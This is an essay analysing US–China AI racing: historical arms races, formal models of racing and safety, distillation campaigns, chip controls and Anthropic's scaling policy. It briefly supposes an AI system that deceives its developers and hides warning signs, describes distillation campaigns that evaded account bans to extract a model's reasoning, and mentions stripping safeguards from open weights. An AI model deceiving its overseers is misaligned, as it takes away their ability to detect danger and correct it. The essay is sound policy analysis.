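A bank can finance an industry without any interest in superintelligence, and a government might restrict travel to protect trade secrets. Panellists at IST's *How China Builds AI Power* also described Chinese AI as competition among companies and local governments, with no central plan. So a few companies in China are trying to build AGI, while the state mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI. The state's priorities could change quickly if the leadership decided that AGI was near, since some companies are already trying to build it.

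This evidence is a problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues both that China is not racing and that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. American politicians and executives have talked about an AI race with China for the better part of a decade, so if Beijing still isn't racing to AGI, the talk cannot have been very provocative so far. His best answer is that the effect depends on what the listener believes. Chinese leaders who think of AI as a technology like electricity will take talk of decisive advantage as marketing. If new models persuade them that AGI is possible, they may remember what Washington said about using AGI to dominate its rivals, and their past calm would then be a poor guide to how they react.

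*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that the United States probably would beat China to AGI, because China is not yet racing. But the US lead might be only a year or two, and by then US racing would have prompted China to race too. The essay challenges advocates who rely on China's slow start to explain what they would do next.

### Races against rivals who were not running

*Are you really in a race?* describes two cases in the twentieth century in which American experts helped start a sprint against a rival who turned out not to be sprinting.

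The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus and might give Hitler a bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and at its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a programme of his own. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. American scientists achieved their first chain reaction six months later. The United States dropped its bombs in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

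The analyst Daniel Ellsberg joined a similar effort at the RAND Corporation. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. US intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming to turn missiles out like sausages. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg saw that the Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to, which undermined his belief that they were planning conquest.

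The essay estimates that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and that the missile scare brought large missile forces forward by about five years. These are guesses. It is also unfair to judge Szilárd only by what turned out to be true, because even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could justify a large programme. The essay also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb. They tested one in 1949, after four years and with the help of spies. The criticism is stronger for the years after 1942, when better intelligence could have shown that Germany had dropped out of the race.

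These cases are better evidence of mistaken races than of provocation. The Manhattan Project was secret and did not cause Germany to start its own. The missile gap is stronger evidence of provocation, because the Soviets did build up their missile forces about five years after the Americans. The essay also links the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history to a speech nine days earlier, on 21 October 1961, in which a US official revealed that the missile gap did not exist. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, so the speech did not cause it.

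The most relevant case may be the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. The Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat, partly because they believed American genetics was ahead, and built the largest such programme in history. Softer rhetoric, or even a public promise to hold back, may therefore do little to slow a rival that has reason to distrust it. This is why treaties usually need a way to check compliance.

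### What each side knows about the other

In these cases a government raced because it misjudged its rival, which suggests that better information would make races safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) tests that idea with a formal model. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability, *x*, and chooses how much to invest in safety, *s*. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so investing in safety slows it down. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and too little safety can cause a disaster that harms both.

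States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, since the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of winning. States that learn they are close together cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the better performer always wins and found that more information can make the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022 draft) found that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, and that when luck matters more, knowing each other's capabilities usually makes everyone safer.

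By the same reasoning, overestimating a rival is dangerous if it makes a comfortable lead look narrow, because the leader then cuts safety needlessly, as the missile-gap planners arguably did. A state that underestimates its rival tends to be more careful, but may panic when it learns the truth. A laggard that overestimates the leader may give up, which lowers the risk.

Saying that a few months' lead would settle everything makes the race look more decisive. Saying that the loser will be enslaved raises enmity, the draft's term for how much each side minds the other winning. In the model, both effects usually lead to less safety. The draft also finds races more dangerous when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because losers tend to be the laggards who cut the most corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. An advocate who provokes a trailing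 rival can therefore raise the risk even if the favoured actor wins.

The model is of limited use for understanding propaganda. Its players have incomplete information but reason correctly from it, and none of them spreads false estimates to win a contract.

### Words, chips and capabilities

Someone who favours backing a leader might accept all of this and still argue that rivals respond to what the other side builds. Chinese officials can count American data centres, and the chip controls cost their companies real money. Compared with these, an essay by a former OpenAI employee hardly matters. China's ambition to lead the world in AI also predates most American talk of AGI.

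This reply is hard to test because the rhetoric and the actions have usually come at the same time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American push towards AGI and the effort to slow China as parts of a single strategy, which produced the export controls of October 2022. If Chinese spending rose afterwards, the increase could be a response to the controls, to the reasons Washington gave for them, or to ChatGPT, which was released the following month.

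Several kinds of evidence could show whether China is reacting to American rhetoric or to chip controls. Evidence for rhetoric would include Chinese internal documents that cite American statements as a reason for a new programme, or a jump in spending after a speech or report when neither the chip rules nor the best American models had changed. A country that feared being cut off from chips would invest in its own chip industry, whereas a country that believed the first to reach superintelligence would rule the world would concentrate its computing power in one or two secret projects. China has so far done much more of the first, which favours the view that it is reacting to chip controls.

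There is little direct evidence about the effect of rhetoric. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington released its AI plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one anecdote, and it describes weaker safety advocates, which is not quite the same as faster development. But it shows how rhetoric can help one side of an argument inside a rival's government without changing anyone's estimate of American capabilities.

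Companies in the United States also cite the rivalry to argue for looser rules, and the evidence is much better there. In 2024 a campaign financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres. Dropping or loosening such rules, like tightening chip controls, helps careless American developers as well as careful ones.

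Even if rivals respond mostly to chip restrictions rather than rhetoric, racing still provokes them, because the essays that argue for racing recommend those restrictions. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and IST's panel thought they were reshaping it. Controls do at least impose some burden on the rival, which a speech does not. Someone who still wants to back a leader could support the controls and drop the talk of dominance, probably losing very little.

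## Whether racing mainly raises a frontier that rivals copy

Racing can speed up even a rival that ignores racing rhetoric. When a leader builds a better model, other developers can train on the model's outputs, hire the people who made it or steal it. At the very least, they learn that such a model is possible. Spillover is the part of a leader's progress that rivals obtain without making it themselves. If spillover is large, helping the favoured actor go faster also helps everyone behind it.

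### How progress reaches rivals

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The invention did not give Google a lasting lead. AI companies have since become more secretive about their methods, but rivals still learn something from a product launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its method. How much DeepSeek relied on copying is disputed. But even a developer that copies nothing gains from knowing that an approach works, because it can devote its computing power to that approach and drop the others.

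Employees also take knowledge to rivals when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies shared first place on Epoch's index this autumn. Someone who backed OpenAI in 2020 as the best hope for careful development was also paying to train the future founders of its closest competitor.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so rivals cannot download them. The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Open weights therefore mostly spread the followers' progress, which reaches American start-ups and criminals alike. Once a Chinese developer has reproduced a frontier capability and released the weights,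 the capability is available to everyone, not only to the two countries racing for it. Nobody can take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards.

A rival that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, and AI companies' security is weak enough that a determined state could do it. But public accusations against Chinese developers have mostly been about smuggled chips and distillation.

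### The distillation campaigns

Distillation leaves evidence because the company selling access to a model keeps records of each customer's queries. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

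Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread their traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. Thousands of such explanations can teach another model to reason. In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as the reward for training another model by trial and error. DeepSeek also collected politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

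Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy its models while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's advance therefore also gave a rival something better to copy.

This account comes from Anthropic, the injured party, which competes with all three companies and wants tighter chip controls. It matched internet addresses and request data to the companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers, but outsiders cannot check the matches. Distillation is also a normal technique that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running dispute over the line between fraud and standard practice.

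The accusations have grown since. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That month Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In July, Moonshot had attributed its Kimi K3 model's performance to original changes in its architecture.

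Large-scale distillation probably happened, but it is much less clear how much of China's progress it explains. Anthropic wrote that the progress depends on it "in significant part" and gave no estimate. By Anthropic's own count, MiniMax sent more than 80 times as many requests as DeepSeek, yet by May a US government testing centre rated a DeepSeek model the most capable Chinese system it had evaluated. Either the number of copied answers matters less than what a developer does with them, or DeepSeek had other sources that Anthropic could not see.

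Gaps in the followers' abilities may also be evidence of copying. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In one test, models had to build attacks using 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 placed third in the world on a general ranking that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain why it was so much weaker at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain few examples of that skill.

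This is plausible, but the most capable American hacking models had only appeared in April, and Kimi K3's developers may have had too little time to catch up. The theory also fits poorly with another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was closer to the American frontier on hacking than overall.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the two groups on hacking alone, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones. It reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026) and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

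| Measured by | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five fields, some tests not public | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Overall, then hacking alone | About 6 months, then about 4 |

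For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the American models that performed similarly, and the lags in the last row are the differences between release dates.

CAISI scores AI models with a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI fits all these values together to best explain the results. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

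How far followers appear to trail the leader depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported itself, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. On three high-school mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within four percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public benchmarks therefore probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

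The same caution applies to Epoch AI's figure of a four-month gap. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows open models trailing by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

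By autumn, the evidence on how closely Chinese models trailed American ones was mixed. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst reported that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 against 83.4), down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). A score gap on one benchmark is weak evidence of how many months behind a model is. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though a recent change in method had widened the gap somewhat. Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and thought the overall gap might grow to nine.

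Rankings also depend on when companies release models. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth between July and September because American companies released new models. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months, but it covers only released models, and either side may have better ones that it has not released. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private, which will make the open-weight lag a poorer guide to China's position.

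### A simple model of racing and copying

The following model is illustrative. Suppose that a single score measures capability, as Epoch's index tries to. The leader gains *l* points a year. The rival gains *r* points a year from its own work, plus *s* points a year for every point by which it trails:

rival's yearly gain = *r* + *s* × gap

The second term is spillover, and it grows with the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The leader's faster progress widens the gap by *l* − *r* points a year and copying narrows it by *s* × gap, so the gap stops changing when the two are equal:

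settled gap = (*l* − *r*) / *s*

Suppose *l* is 15 points a year, *r* is 9 and *s* is 1.2, so the rival copies a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 5 points, which the leader covers in four months, so the rival stays four months behind. From then on the rival improves as fast as the leader, gaining 9 points a year from its own work and 6 from copying. These numbers are invented, but *l* is close to the recent pace of the best score on Epoch AI's index, which rose from 150 to about 159 between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 13 points a year.

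Now the leader races, and *l* rises to 20. The gap settles at 9.2 points and the lag becomes 5.5 months. Suppose the dangerous capability everybody is racing for lies 50 points above the leader's present level. The leader now reaches it in 30 months instead of 40, and the rival reaches it in about 35.5 months instead of 44. The leader arrives 10 months sooner and the rival 8.5 months sooner, so racing has added six weeks to the lead.

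The result depends heavily on *s*. The table shows when the rival reaches the same level if it starts 5 points behind. In every row, the leader reaches that level in 40 months without racing and 30 months with it.

| Spillover *s* | Rival arrives, no racing (*l* = 15) | Rival arrives, racing (*l* = 20) | Rival arrives sooner by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73 months | 73 months | 0 months |
| 1.2 | 44 months | 35.5 months | 8.5 months |
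| 6 | 40.8 months | 31.1 months | 9.7 months |

With no spillover, the gap grows every year without levelling off, and the rival's arrival date does not depend on the leader. Racing then works as its advocates intend. As spillover (*s*) grows, the gap shrinks towards zero and the rival also gains almost all of the leader's extra speed.

Spillover also limits the lead. The lag in years is (1 − *r*/*l*)/*s*, which cannot exceed 1/*s*. If *s* is 1.2, the lag is at most ten months, however fast the leader goes.

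An advocate of racing could fairly point out that racing nearly doubled the capability gap, from 5 points to 9.2. The ten-month ceiling would hold as long as the rival could copy as quickly as before, but once AI speeds up AI research, an enormous amount of progress could happen in ten months.

If racing also provokes the rival into raising its own rate from 9 to 12, the lag returns to four months and the leader is no further ahead than before. Both sides then arrive ten months sooner.

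Stealing a model's weights closes the gap in one step, unlike the steady copying in the formula. If nothing else changed, the gap would grow back to about 3 of its original 5 points within ten months. But a thief who could use the stolen model for AI research would also raise its own rate. A developer can get some of this benefit without stealing anything. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers already use American models as tools in their own research, so that access to a rival's product raises *r* as well as *s*.

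### Copying or the rival's own work

The measured lag does not determine *r* and *s* separately. A four-month lag fits *r* = 9 and *s* = 1.2, but it fits equally well if the rival makes no progress of its own and *s* = 3, or if the rival is strong, with *r* = 12 and *s* = 0.6. In effect, Anthropic and Moonshot disagree about which of these is closest to the truth.

If Chinese developers mostly copy, racing does almost nothing to lengthen the lead. With *r* at zero and *s* at 3, the lag stays at four months whether the leader gains 15 points a year or 20. Blocking the copying would leave the rival with very little. If Chinese developers mostly do their own work, racing does more, since with *r* = 12 and *s* = 0.6 the lag would settle at eight months, but blocking distillation would not stop China. So the claim that China depends on stolen American progress supports stopping the theft much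 more than it supports making American progress faster.

*s* is presumably much higher among American companies than between the countries, because the companies buy similar chips and hire each other's staff. The lead among them has been changing within weeks, which is about what the model predicts for a very high *s*. Helping one careful company go faster is therefore likely to speed up its careless competitors too.

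The two rates are also linked. A company can make distillation harder by limiting access to its best model, as Anthropic did in April when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But companies pay for computing power partly by selling access, so a leader that lowers *s* this way may lower *l* too.

### What it would take to get a year ahead

Anthropic's scenario of a 12 to 24 month lead relies on changing *r* and *s*, mainly by limiting the rival's computing power. With fewer chips, the rival can do fewer experiments and only smaller training runs, which lowers its own rate. Anthropic argues that a chip shortage also limits copying, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Filters against distillation and better protection of the weights would lower *s* directly.

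The model gives a rough estimate of how large the changes must be. With *l* at 15, a 12-month lead is a gap of 15 points. Chip controls that only slowed the rival's own work could not produce that lead. Even if the rival made no progress of its own, it would settle ten months behind with *s* still at 1.2. If *r* stays at 9, *s* has to fall by two-thirds, to 0.4, for a 12-month lead and to 0.2 for a 24-month lead. If controls also cut *r* in half, *s* would only have to fall to 0.7 for a 12-month lead and to 0.35 for a 24-month lead.

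Widening the lead also takes time. Even if the rival stopped completely, the lead would grow by only one month each month, so going from four months to 12 would take eight months, and reaching 24 would take 20. Anthropic's scenario is set in 2028, so the lower end of its 12-to-24-month range is within reach if the controls work soon and well. The upper end would require Chinese progress to nearly stop.

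### How the controls have fared

For much of 2026 the controls had large holes, several of which Anthropic lists. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because the rules covered chip sales but not remote use. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, according to The Decoder.

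Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China also weakened the controls, since legal sales raise *r* in the model. The shortage had not ended by late November, however many H200s had arrived. A person familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the computing power available inside China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, Chinese companies face licensing requirements to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to stretch to 12 or more if it loses overseas access entirely, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The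 new rule could delay that release into 2027.

These reports are the best evidence so far that the follower can be slowed, but they are not proof. The Z.ai delay began before the chip rule could have had much effect, so it supports the claim about distillation more than the one about chips. Most of the delays are forecasts from unnamed sources. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that same month, built on an existing model a quarter the size of the planned one. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe. A company that loses one source of chips or training data will try others, so some of the initial slowdown will wear off.

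### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

The standard objection to controls is that they push China to make its own chips, and there is some evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and adapting its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. Moonshot, which has preferred overseas providers, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst credits part of this year's Chinese gains to researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware and doubts that the controls are achieving their purpose.

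Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips through the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund years before the controls began, and that China still cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, controls do little to speed up China's chip industry, because it would get the same support without them.

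The hardware gap is very large for now. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models. Matching one Rubin on that measure would take 25 of Huawei's chips, each with half the memory. China can make up some of the difference by using more chips, if it can manufacture enough of them.

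Both sides may be right, but about different years. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips become customers for Huawei, and their engineers write the software that makes Huawei's chips usable. This work does little for Chinese developers in 2027 but may help them a great deal in 2032. In the model, controls that cut *r* from 9 to 6 would widen the lag from four months to six. If China's own chips later pushed *r* to 12, the lag would shrink to two months, half its original length. Controls therefore make more sense for people who expect AGI within two or three years than for people who expect it in ten. Someone who thinks the date is very uncertain should weigh the later loss against the earlier gain.

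### Who benefits when copying gets harder

Chip controls favour the United States and its allies, which make the chips and the machines that produce them. Most other ways of slowing spillover protect whoever is ahead. Secrecy, secure weights and filters against distillation would protect a careless American company, or a Chinese one that had pulled ahead, just as well as they protect Anthropic.

This matters to anyone who cannot choose the leader. With *s* at 1.2, a favoured actor that fell behind would settle at most ten months behind the leader, and usually less. With *s* at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, it would settle two years behind.

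## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Even if the favoured actor gets ahead and its rivals copy too slowly to catch up, the case for backing it still assumes that it will slow down when its systems become dangerous. Aschenbrenner's plan to use six months of a lead for safety depends on this assumption. If the leader uses those months to get even further ahead, the lead has not improved safety.

### How much safety a lead can buy

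*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). As in the later model of two racing states, a team's score is *c* − *s*, but here the team with the highest score always builds the AI. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

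Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who builds the AI if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the front team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the front team chooses safety *s*, the second can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The second team compares two payoffs:

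- overtaking: *s* − Δ, its chance of success at that lower level of safety
- staying behind: *s*(1 − *e*), the front team's chance of success, discounted by enmity

Staying behind is at least as good for the second team when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The front team can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. If it took more precautions, the second team would cut its own and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

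With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the front team's safety is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Hostile rhetoric can therefore cancel the gain from a longer lead. A campaign that doubles the lead from 0.15 to 0.3 but also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1 leaves safety unchanged at 0.3. Nobody has measured enmity or leads in these units, so the model is useful for predicting the direction of the effects but not their size.

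Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes every version of the race safer. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
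| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger throughout the table, which supports having fewer projects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer, similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. However, more teams can mean less danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

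Teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. Today's companies are closest to the case where every team knows the others' capabilities, since public rankings show within days how close their competitors are, although they cannot see each other's unreleased models.

The model supports concentration but not any particular leader, since every team in it has the same preferences. It also assumes what advocates need to show, that the front team will convert its whole lead into safety. The team in the model does this because it knows the risk exactly and gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be. A real leader might underestimate the danger or want a bigger lead for its own sake, so Δ/*e* is best read as the most safety that a lead can provide.

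### Racing to win and building a usable lead

A developer that only wants to finish first should put everything into speed, but one that wants time for safety should aim for a wide lead. This second developer would protect its weights, support measures that slow its rivals, and stop accelerating once its lead was wide enough. If China is well behind and AGI is close, this second developer might do better by going slower than it could.

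An advocate can look in advance for signs that a developer would spend its lead on safety. A developer that intends to do so should be able to explain how much time it wants, what it would do with that time and what would make it slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. The danger grows as the leading firm moves further above that level. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make it easier to sustain a slower pace. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, there is an equilibrium in which both race, so better safety research does not guarantee that either firm will wait for it.

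*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance of capabilities is safest. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas firms that interact repeatedly need to see whether the other has slowed down.

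*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how dangerous corner-cutting has to be before caution can last. In a simplified version of its game, each of two developers either always plays safe or always cuts corners. If both play safe, they earn 59 points each. If only one does, the one cutting corners earns about 122, provided no disaster follows, and the safe one earns 5.4. When the chance of disaster is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to cut corners. Between 52% and 92%, it is also stable for both to play safe, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do. The payoffs are invented, but they show that a prize this large can outweigh a danger most people would consider intolerable.

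### The critics of *The Adolescence of Technology*

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned at length about the dangers of AI, but called stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, fundamentally untenable. He offered "a path to a slight moderation". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with three other critics, Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

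Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. He allowed that Amodei might feel unable to raise the subject in public. But if a company has not prepared to slow down, its lead is unlikely to be much use when slowing down becomes necessary.

Harlan Stewart, quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed a change in the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that developers should assume alignment might be very hard unless they had enough evidence that it was not. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before taking much more significant action. A leader waiting for that evidence might get it too late, because a system that can deceive its developers could hide the warning signs.

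The critics' reading of what Amodei wrote about slowing down is fair but incomplete. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which widens the gap without making anyone go faster, and Mowshowitz agreed with him on that. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for wanting a lead. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts the best staff and its competitors copy its safety practices to win them back. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The leading company has the most influence of this kind on its competitors, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

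A company that needs its lead for influence cannot easily spend it on a long pause. Amodei adds that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not first. Citing this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is drawing others into the race to superintelligence as well as the Race to the Top. If being second would work nearly as well, a company has less reason to accept the acceleration that comes with being first.

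### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions required specific safeguards at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

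Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that unconditional promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would then lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still plans some safeguards regardless of what others do, but it now commits to delays only in certain situations:

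- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** There is strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

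The first commitment resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that formula, the front team is as careful as its lead allows, and not careful at all if it has no lead. Anthropic also reasons like the front team, which loses to a less careful rival if it slows down too much.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Advocates of a single leader fear that situation most, and it looks very much like the present one. The evidence Anthropic requires is also hard to get, because competitors keep their best unreleased models secret. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and admitting to one would oblige it to slow down.

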